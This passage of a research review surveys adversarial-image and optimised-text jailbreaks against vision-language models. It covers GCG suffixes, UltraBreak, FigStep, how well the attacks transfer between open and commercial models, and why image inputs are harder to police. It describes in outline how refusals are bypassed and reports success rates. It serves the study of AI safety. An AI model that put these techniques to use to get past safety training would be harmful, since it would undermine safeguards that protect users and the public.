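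Carlini and colleagues also describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but they measured the pixel changes needed to attack it as only about three to five times smaller.

Images reach the language model as vectors, so the successful image attacks showed that some input vectors lead to harmful output. Based on this, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that ordinary text tokens could have the same effect and that text attacks with a stronger search would find them.

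### A narrow set of sentences with a broad effect

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) also used white-box access. They attacked MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had stronger safety training. Their target answers were 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole. They optimised the image using only these sentences, without any harmful requests.

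Such an image made the models produce more sentences of the same kind and, to the researchers' surprise, comply with requests on other subjects. They tested MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests, collected ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied. They set no limit on how much the adversarial image's pixels could change, and the optimised text took up as many tokens as the image.

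| Type of request | Ordinary image | Adversarial image | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |

The first two types resemble the 66 sentences. Compliance still rose for the two that do not, by 42.2 percentage points for disinformation and 33.9 for violent crime.

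Qi and colleagues compare their method to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a new task by optimising its input without changing its weights. In their account, the image acts like a handful of examples of harmful behaviour, and the model generalises from them. This is plausible, but these success rates can't show whether the model works this way internally.

Optimising for the 66 sentences doesn't seem to always produce the broad effect. In the text column, text optimised for the same sentences roughly halved compliance with requests about violence and crime. MiniGPT-4's refusals were also weak to begin with, since it complied about half the time with two of the four types of request when shown an ordinary image.

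The LLaVA result is stronger evidence because that model was better guarded. On 1,225 prompts designed to draw out toxic language, the strongest image tested raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%. The equivalent increases were from 34.8% to 67.2% on MiniGPT-4 and from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP. However, these figures measure toxic language, which a model can produce without complying with a dangerous request.

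### Optimised text catches up on jailbreaks

Qi and colleagues judged their text attack weaker than their image attacks because it took about 12 times as much computation and raised the probability of the target sentences less, even compared with image attacks that could change a photograph only slightly. They were cautious about this conclusion because they had no theoretical guarantee of it, and noted that better search methods might narrow the gap.

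Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better method, GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Balakrishnan and colleagues later turned prompts made with GCG into pictures. GCG searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that follows the request and usually makes no sense to a person. The researchers optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some suffixes also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect.

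This result supports the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues, but the increase from 8% to 98% on Vicuna isn't all due to better searching. Carlini and colleagues required a particular toxic phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request. An older search method also reached 98% on Vicuna in Zou and colleagues' study. GCG had a clearer advantage on the better-guarded Llama 2, where the older method reached only 35%.

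*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared GCG with adversarial images on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 Chat. The researchers again had white-box access, and the optimised text had as many tokens as an image. The table gives the best success rate for images that stayed close to a photograph.

| Goal | Ordinary photograph | Adversarial image | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with a harmful request | 4% | 92% | 82% |
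| Output one fixed sentence | 0% | 100% | 13.5% |
| Repeat the user's text inside a command | 0% | 96% | 0% |

For jailbreaks, the image was only 10 percentage points ahead. That lead is weak evidence of a real difference, because the test used 100 requests and the researchers tried several images. The image attack's success also depended on how much the pixels could change. It was only 8% to 10% under the tightest limits, rose under looser ones, and then fell to 64% with no limit. Bailey and colleagues suspect that in the jailbreak tests with larger changes, the model learned to give the target opening without answering the request.

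Images had a much larger advantage when the attacker needed exact output. Strict scoring explains part of the gap for the fixed sentence, because the text attack often produced the right sentence and then added wrong tokens. But it never got the model to repeat the user's text in the required form. The evidence that text attacks are weaker is therefore much stronger for precise control of the output than for jailbreaks.

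### Comparison with a policy-based prompt

In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues optimised an image to imitate a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as if it had moved to Rome. The written instruction worked on all 20 test questions. Without it, the best image worked on 85% of them and an ordinary image on none. Besides repeating the false claim, the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

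This is the closest of these experiments to a policy-based jailbreak, because the image reproduced much of the effect of a text prompt. But the prompt stated a false fact instead of a policy, and there was no refusal to overcome. The effect also shrank to 10% or less when the image had to stay very close to the original photograph.

The image probably did not contain a hidden copy of the instruction. Other researchers had tried to make an image's vectors resemble those of a written prompt, but couldn't get them close enough to change the model's behaviour much. Bailey and colleagues found the same in informal tests, and succeeded only when they optimised the image to reproduce the model's answers to the prompt instead. So even if an image could produce the same answers as a written policy, that would not show that the model follows policies written in images.

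Policy-based prompts and adversarial images can both be universal, but a policy works through its meaning and can survive rewording, whereas an adversarial image depends on its pixel values. In early experiments for *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) found that the rounding from saving and reloading an image could be enough to disrupt the attack.

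The two attacks also require different access. Anyone who can type a message can try a policy-based prompt, but computing an adversarial image requires the weights and gradients of the target or a surrogate model. A moderator can read a false policy and work out its purpose, but may notice nothing unusual in an altered photograph. However, some of the optimised patches made by Bailey and colleagues developed recognisable text and objects.

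### Newer open models

Later studies found the same weakness in many more models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* covers more than 40 open VLMs, including some built on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Every optimised image broke the model it was made for but mostly failed on others. Breaking a VLM took a similar amount of optimisation whether or not its language model had received safety training. Optimising a single image to break eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it to break one.

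Many of these were research models, whose refusals may have been weaker than those of commercial products. LLaVA complied with 4% of harmful requests even when given an ordinary photograph, which led Bailey and colleagues to suspect that training it to process images had undone some of its safety training.

Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested three VLMs from 2024 and the older LLaVA-1.5, optimising one image for each. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests.

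| Model | No attack | Text suffix | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9 | 23.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4 | 40.1 | 72.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 26.6 | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 33.2 | 87.3 |

The images clearly weakened refusals on all four models. The comparison with text is less fair, because the general-purpose suffix was designed to transfer between models, while each image was tailored to one model. The results also depended heavily on the target answers. On Phi-3.5-Vision, an image optimised for a different set produced unsafe answers only 20.5% of the time. The judge evaluated each answer without the request, so it could not assess whether an unsafe answer was relevant.

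*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* extends the tests to models from 2025, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Its optimised images outperformed those made with earlier methods.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that the harmful signal in LLaVA-type models is already present in the vision encoder's output, before it reaches the language model. Models with an encoder trained to withstand altered images produced substantially less toxic text under white-box attack, even without training specifically against jailbreaks. It is unclear whether this applies to models without a vision encoder, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

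A high success rate can also overstate how much control an attacker has over a model's answers. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many published rates combine two outcomes: changing a model's answer and making it say what the attacker wants. They gave four open VLMs harmless questions and ordinary-looking photographs with an attack blended in. By an automatic text comparison, 66.4% of the answers changed noticeably. Only 0.76% contained anything related to the attacker's chosen message, and two of 6,615 contained it almost word for word.

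The average includes BLIP-2, which showed no detectable change in any of its 2,205 answers, while the other models changed at least 99% of theirs. Liu and Lao tested whether an attacker could control the output, not whether the model would refuse, and their way of blending the attack into photographs partly erased the message, so their results don't contradict the high jailbreak rates in the other studies. They show that an image can disrupt a model thoroughly without giving the attacker precise control.

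Images do not always work better than text on newer systems. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B with a separate detector screening for harmful content. As larger changes were permitted, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.8% for images and from 24.4% to 45.2% for text. These attacks were designed to fool the detector, so they provide little evidence about the model's own refusals. The amount of change may also not be comparable between pixels and words.

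No direct test of refusal described here includes an open model released in 2026, although any research group with enough computing power could run such a test on Gemma 4.

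## Whether adversarial images work across models

Companies keep the weights of most commercial models private, so attackers usually prepare an adversarial image on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and then try it on the target. Text suffixes that jailbreak language models and altered photographs that fool image classifiers had both transferred this way, so researchers had reason to expect that images that jailbreak VLMs would too.

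### Over 40 open models and little transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested this expectation on more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could check which shared parts, if any, help an image transfer. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

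Attacking 30 models one at a time produced images that had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. In each of three groups of eight models, an image optimised on all eight at once jailbroke all of them but no model outside the group.

The researchers then tried targets that were almost copies of the attacked model. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made to attack one of them raised the harmfulness score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

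Further training weakened the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack. Adding a separate training stage for the projector removed the effect completely. Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, as Qwen did for Qwen3-VL, while others train both together from the start. An image made on a model trained in one stage did not work on its two-stage counterpart, although both started from identical parts.

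Transfer improved with larger groups of surrogates that were very similar to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine near-identical models, chose one as the target and optimised images on one, two or eight of the others. With eight, the score on the target came close to the maximum, except when the target was the two-stage model, which still resisted the attack. An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model, but a product built by lightly fine-tuning a public model could be more exposed, because the public model and other models built from it would make good surrogates.

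Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. They also examine an earlier paper that reported finding some. That paper counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of its example requests to the same model with no image, they got a nearly identical answer. Claims of transfer therefore need a baseline compliance rate without the attack, and several later claims have an incomplete baseline or none.

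### The same failure in an early-fusion model

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Chameleon, Meta's family of early-fusion models. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed set. This conversion blocks gradients, so the researchers optimised their images using a smooth approximation of it. On the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, their best universal image succeeded on 72.5% of 80 harmful requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack and 50.0% for the best universal text suffix.

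They then tried the same attacks on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon and on LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Attack prepared on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Universal image | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Text suffix, best of three | 6.3 | 41.3 |

The image's gain on LLaVA-1.6 was one extra request out of 80. Text attacks did much better, but not reliably. The suffix optimised on the most requests scored only 7.5% on LLaVA-1.6, slightly less than no attack.

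The 72.5% result for images needs a qualification because Rando and colleagues measured it with their approximation still in place. In a related test with a separate image for each request, images made with the same approximation succeeded 70.0% of the time on Chameleon-7B, but none worked after the model converted them to tokens in the normal way. If an image does not work on its own model under normal conditions, its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer. Images made with a second approximation are better evidence, because they still worked 47.5% of the time on Chameleon-7B under normal processing but scored 0.0% on Chameleon-30B and 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6. Chameleon-30B was also an unusually hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the plain requests.

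### Changing the input and changing a model's internal vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, try to explain why text jailbreaks transfer when image jailbreaks mostly do not. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer because they change the input, which different models share. Representation-space attacks change one model's internal vectors, so in their view these attacks transfer only when the models' internal vectors happen to line up.

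Two networks can give the same output for every input but respond differently when an attacker changes their internal numbers. Suppose network A turns an input into two internal numbers, 3 and 5, and outputs the first. Network B stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Both output 3, and they agree on every other input too, so a change to the input always affects their outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 2 to the first internal number in each network, network A outputs 5 and network B still outputs 3.

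The general version works in the same way. Network A turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and combines them using a vector of weights, w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. In the example, Q swaps the two numbers. The matrices cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

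If an attacker changes x, the outputs still agree, and the attack transfers exactly. If the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal vector, the output of network A changes by w · δ and the output of network B changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

These two changes are equal only if Q happens to leave the effect of δ along w the same, and most matrices do not.

Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of the effect survives if Q is a random rotation, which may include a reflection. For a δ of fixed length, the most damaging direction for network A is the direction of w itself. The transfer ratio R is the effect on network B divided by the effect on network A:

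R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation points Qw in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)). In Chameleon-7B the vectors that enter the language model have 4,096 numbers, and for H = 4,096 the average is 0.012. Network B would typically feel about 1% of the intended effect, and half the time the effect would go in the wrong direction.

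A heading in the paper says that the size of the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the formula gives a much slower decline. The typical size falls as 1/√H, so it takes four times as many dimensions to halve it. Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially:

Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

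The derivation is correct, but its result for data-space attacks follows directly from the assumption that both networks agree on every input. Real models agree on most ordinary inputs but may disagree on the strange ones an attacker searches for. The argument is therefore consistent with text jailbreaks transferring, but can't be used to predict how often they do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

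### Experiments on classifiers, language models and VLMs

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel changes worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to prepare them. Changes to internal vectors fooled the classifiers they were prepared on but worked much less well on the others. The internal changes that transferred best were in the earliest layer tested, where the networks had probably diverged least.

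The paper's experiments on language models used soft prompts, which are vectors that are fed straight into the model and do not correspond to any words. Across eight models from different developers or generations, a soft prompt that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on the others. The optimisation gave very different results from one run to the next, which the paper lists as a limitation.

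Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between the versions' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed models. This matches the VLM results, in which only near-identical models shared a weakness. But a second measure, which compares the overall arrangement of many vectors, was as high as 0.99 for some independent pairs, so that kind of similarity is evidently not enough for transfer.

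The test closest to the original puzzle used 16 Prismatic VLMs, the family in which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimised each text suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same suffix. Transfer seemed stronger between models that shared a language model, while the vision encoder seemed to make no difference.

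The image encoder is unlikely to have affected these results, because the researchers sent no images. Their test shows that typed suffixes transfer between the language models inside these VLMs, though some of the successful transfers were probably between closely related models. The contrast with adversarial images is still informative, because those transferred no better between VLMs that shared a language model.

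In a final experiment, the researchers optimised the vectors that the projector passes to the language model, rather than the image's pixels. These changes did transfer between VLMs, which suggests that image attacks lose their effect in the steps before the language model. Outsiders cannot use this attack on a commercial product, because it accepts images and not vectors.

The paper's abstract attributes the transfer to alignment between the models' vectors after the projector, but Gupta and colleagues found no pair of VLMs with similar image vectors at that point. Later in the paper, they suggest instead that the language models are similar enough for the change to transfer. Either way, their similarity scores do not yet predict when an internal change will transfer.

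### Whether pixels act as internal changes

Gupta and colleagues' explanation for images assumes that text is the data of a VLM, while an image is like a brain implant that acts directly on the model's internal activity. But anyone can send the same image file to any VLM, so pixels are part of the shared input just as words are. Altering them is therefore a data-space attack by the paper's definition. The classifier experiment shows that pixel changes can transfer between networks, so using pixels does not in itself prevent an attack from transferring.

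A VLM's language model receives only the vectors that the encoder and projector produce. Two VLMs with different projectors can turn the same altered photograph into vectors with very different effects. This would explain why sharing a language model or an encoder did not help images transfer. Malik and colleagues found the harmful signal already present in the encoder's output, but another projector may turn that signal into something harmless. The failure to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models also fits this explanation, since their training treats the projector differently.

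However, some pixel changes transfer between VLMs with different encoders and projectors. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs slightly so that models would describe a different scene, such as a market. They prepared the images using three open encoders, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three encoders, so transfer depends heavily on how the images are altered.

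These rates measure how often models mistook what they saw, which gave them nothing to refuse, so they are not jailbreak rates. But they rule out the general claim that pixel changes, like changes to a model's internals, work only on the model they were made for. Transfer may depend instead on whether the altered image uses something that many encoders represent in a similar way. For example, different encoders all have to recognise a market scene, so an image that suggests one can fool many of them, while an image that exploits an accident of one model's training lacks this reason to transfer.

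Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a search would find so many accidents because there are far more possible images than text suffixes. By their rough count, there are about 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. An enormous number of images may therefore break any given model, and nothing in the search favors those that also break others. This would also explain why breaking eight models at once was as quick as breaking one. If they are right, restricting the search should improve transfer even if the models' internal vectors stay as different as before.

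Internal similarity seems to matter for text too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that, across 20 open-weight models, a text jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and if the two models represented text in similar ways. So text and images probably differ only in degree. Language models are much more alike in how they process words than VLMs are in how they process pixel noise.

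### UltraBreak

Cui, Li and colleagues introduced *UltraBreak* in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. The method restricts the search to sturdier image patterns and aims for the general meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. They prepared a single image on one surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tried it on other models. They paired the image with text that pushed the model towards compliance, so the text could account for some of the success.

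Their results make it possible to separate the two. The table shows percentage success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for four models they did not use to make the image. The third column is for the same wording without an image, and the fourth is for that wording with an image made without the restrictions.

| Target | Plain request | Wording only | Wording and unrestricted image | Wording and UltraBreak image |
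|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounted for almost all of the effect. On the other three models, the image made a large difference, and the restricted image did much better than the unrestricted one. This difference was too large, and too specific to one image, to be explained mainly by the fact that adding even a blank image can make some VLMs more permissive. The results on these three models are clear cases of transfer, and they support the suggestion that an unrestricted search fails because it has too many solutions to choose from.

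In the same experiments, an adversarial image attack again failed to transfer to other models. The attack, UMK, optimises an image together with a text suffix. It succeeded on 70.0% of AdvBench requests on the surrogate model but averaged 5.2% on five other models, slightly below the 6.0% for plain requests.

The evidence for commercial models is much weaker. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models even at release, and left out the most harmful requests for ethical reasons. The average success rate rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with UltraBreak. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, which would make the gain roughly 18 extra answers out of 150. The paper does not report the success rate on these models with the attack's wording alone, so the image's share of the gain is unknown.

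The restricted search also produced patterns that resemble letters, instead of the shapeless noise that the unrestricted search produced. Cui and colleagues suggest that such patterns transfer because developers train many VLMs to read text in images. If so, the restricted images transfer better because they are closer to the typographic images that VLMs learn to read.

### A multi-faceted attack and its image component

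*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines misleading text with an image whose vectors resemble those of a false system prompt. Human judges rated the combined attack successful 58.5% of the time across 17 VLMs. The abstract gives 52.8% for commercial models, but the nine commercial results in the paper average 52.2%. None of these figures measures image transfer alone, because the text may have caused much of the success.

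The paper reports the image's separate effect for six open models. Its average of 59.6% includes MiniGPT-4, whose encoder the researchers used to make the image. Without MiniGPT-4, the average rose from 14.5% with no attack to 53.5% with the image. The individual results varied widely:

| Target | No attack | Image only | Text component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 57.5% |
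| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% | 57.5% |

The attack transferred substantially to four of the five models. On the fifth, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the rise was small, and the full attack did no better than its text component alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to visual representations that many VLMs share. This is plausible for older models, which often used closely related encoders, but Schaeffer's team had found that a shared encoder was not enough for transfer. The results may differ because Yang's search tried to match the meaning of a prompt, while Schaeffer's tried to match exact answers.

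An image that stands in for a false system prompt is also the closest this literature comes to a policy-based jailbreak in image form. However, the paper compares it only with no attack. Also testing an image matched to a harmless system prompt would have shown whether the false prompt's meaning carried over or the altered image just disrupted the models' refusals.

### Newer models and feedback from the target

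*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent positive result, on much newer models. It searches for a range of working images on Qwen3-VL-8B, guided by small classifiers that learn from the target models' responses. The images succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma-3-12B, where plain typed requests succeeded about 5% of the time. On commercial models, the rates were 41.9% for GPT-5.6 and 47.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

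The classifiers had already learned how the targets respond, so this is not strictly transfer. But that feedback may not be essential. FORCE, an earlier method designed to rely less on the surrogate's quirks, reached 66.1% on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B in the same tests, and its description mentions no such feedback. Zhang and colleagues did not report FORCE results for the two commercial models, so the feedback could matter more there.

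The averages also cover requests of very different severity. The 13 topics include health, legal and financial advice. Cui and colleagues removed these three subjects from one of their own test sets because models may reasonably differ on whether such requests are harmful. On InternVL3.5-8B, Zhang and colleagues' images succeeded 83.8% of the time on health consultation and 28.1% on malware. A rate of 42% on GPT-5.6 therefore doesn't mean the model would give dangerous help 42% of the time.

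Several methods now produce adversarial images that transfer between open VLMs of moderate size. The failures to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues documented in 2024 therefore seem to reflect the limits of the usual way of searching for such images more than a property of images themselves. The evidence for leading commercial models comes from one study, which used those models' responses to guide the attack.

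### Readable policies and pixel noise

If an attack transfers by using something that models share, readable text should transfer more easily than pixel noise. Developers train VLMs to read, so two models given the same page should recover much the same words even if their encoders and projectors have little in common. A policy-based jailbreak depends on those words rather than on exact pixel values. HiddenLayer's claim that one typed template works on almost all models is consistent with this, although the company offers little evidence for it.

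Cui and colleagues included FigStep in their tests, which allows a rough comparison between its readable images and UltraBreak's optimised ones. On SafeBench, FigStep averaged 66.5% on the five models other than the surrogate, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak and 40.6% for plain requests. Readable text was thus nearly as effective without any optimisation. The comparison slightly favours FigStep, because it used a new image for each request, while UltraBreak used one image for all of them.

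But a model that reads a request may still refuse it. On LLaVA-1.6, FigStep succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 80.3% for plain typed requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded only 17.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half the rate of the optimised images. Both models can presumably read large printed words, so most of those failures were probably refusals. A policy can transfer between models because they can all read it, but being able to read it also allows them to recognise what is being requested.

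Most current VLMs could therefore probably read a policy from a picture. The attack's success would depend on whether each model treats the words as instructions and whether it then refuses. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that models differ widely in these responses to pictures of other jailbreaks.

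## Why continuous inputs are thought harder to police

In their 2023 work on adversarial images, Qi and colleagues called image input a "weak link" because it is continuous and has so many values. The full argument has five premises: there are far more possible images than prompts, attackers can search them efficiently using gradients, safety training covers them thinly, text filters cannot process them, and nobody can write a list of forbidden pixel patterns. Only some of these premises depend on continuity. Thin safety training and unsuitable filters would be problems for any second kind of input that developers had neglected, even a discrete one.

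### Counting the possible inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each value in a photograph by up to eight levels, which leaves 17 options per value. The number of variants of that one photograph is

17^150,528 ≈ 10^185,000

A 200-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has (10^5)^200 = 10^1,000 possible versions, most of them gibberish. Qi and colleagues compared the number of possible images and texts for MiniGPT-4, where an image takes up as much room as 32 tokens. They counted about 10^362,507 images, with 256 possible levels for each pixel value, and 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

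These numbers alone are weak evidence that images are harder to police. Both sets have more members than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80), so no attacker or defender could go through either one. A larger set doesn't make random guessing easier either. If one input in a trillion breaks a model, guessing takes about a trillion tries regardless of the size of the set. Text can also match the image count if it is long enough. There are as many possible prompts of about 37,000 tokens as there are versions of the photograph above, and many current models accept longer prompts. The difficulty depends more on how common harmful inputs are, how close they lie to ordinary ones, and how easily a search can find them.

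A stronger form of the premise comes from geometry. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, studied image classifiers using the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, most points in a region lie close to its edge. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Take a class of images, such as cats, to which the classifier assigns no more than half the cube. A random cat picture is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of an image that gets a different label, with a probability of at least

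1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class. U would be 1 if cat pictures were spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they crowd into a smaller part of it. For ε = 10, the exponential term is about 10^−136, so adversarial examples would be almost certain for any moderate U. A distance of 10 is also small. In a 224-by-224 image it amounts to a typical change of under seven levels per value.

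But U is very large for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, estimated how much of the cube different classes occupy. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, their average estimate implies a U of at least about 10^35,000. The formula then gives a number far below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

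They also tested the effect of size directly by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels wide, training 192 classifiers, and measuring the smallest changes that fooled them. Larger images were consistently easier to attack. On the seed photographs, for a classifier built on the CLIP encoder, the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of images was ten times smaller at the largest size than at the smallest. But the largest images have 39 times as many values, so the total distance ε roughly doubled. A bigger image mainly lets an attacker spread the change more thinly. This helps an attacker who wants to hide the change, but a user jailbreaking a model doesn't need to hide it from themselves.

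Researchers also dispute the cause of the size effect. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the vulnerability of common networks grows with the square root of the number of input values, but the proof covers only networks at the start of training. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the data matter more than the dimension. In their test case, they enlarge pictures of handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, which adds dimensions but no content. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible.

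*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) compares attacks on small language models by how many bits of the input the attacker controls. Choosing one token from 50,000 gives an attacker about 16 bits. Setting that token's internal vector directly gives 8,192 bits, if the vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each. On one model, an attacker had to choose about eight tokens to dictate one output token, but could do the same by setting about a twenty-fourth of one token's vector. Per bit controlled, the two attacks were similarly strong. Continuous input may therefore give an attacker more control simply because it carries more information.

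Fort points to multimodal models as a practical case, since images reach the language model as vectors. However, someone who sends a picture controls only its pixels, and the encoder limits which vectors those pixels can produce. Fort's experiments also measured exact control of the output and did not test refusal.

### Searching with gradients

Gradients are a stronger reason than input size to think images are harder to police. An attacker can use one gradient calculation to work out how to adjust every value in an image with 150,528 values, whereas a 200-token prompt has about 20 million possible single-token swaps.

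Early comparisons made this advantage look larger than it was, because text searches of the time were poor. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a text search on LLaMA, a language model without safety training, succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question and 2% when they came before it. The later GCG method was nearly as effective as images for jailbreaks, though not for exact control.

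Computing gradients requires a model's weights, and images optimized with them often fail on other models, so this premise applies mainly to open models. It matters little for policy-based jailbreaks, which people can write without gradients.

### Thin safety training

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) that multimodal models typically inherit their safety from the underlying language model and get little safety training of their own, partly because harmful examples with images are harder to collect. If so, a harmful request should be more likely to succeed when the harmful content is in the image rather than the text.

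Models often respond less safely to harmful requests when images are involved. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a pilot test in which 98.3% of answers were safe when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when only the image did. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, measured attack success rates on a Qwen model of 1.8% for text and 51.2% for text with images. These gaps are much larger than the one Li and colleagues found for plain requests shown as pictures of words. When a harmful scene accompanies an innocent question, the model has to infer the danger, so part of the gap reflects a harder task rather than a weaker refusal.

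Several teams have examined the models' internals to find out where refusal fails. They disagree on whether images and text share a safety mechanism.

### Shared or separate safety neurons

The ten models that Li and colleagues tested evidently refuse harmful scenes partly through the neurons they use to refuse typed requests. When the models saw a harmful scene with a neutral typed message, suppressing those neurons lowered refusals on nine of the ten models, and by about 20 percentage points on average over all ten. This is evidence against two separate mechanisms, although the number of neurons involved seems to suggest them, with the one for scenes barely developed. Li and colleagues found dozens of neurons in each model that drive the refusal of typed requests, but at most nine for harmful scenes.

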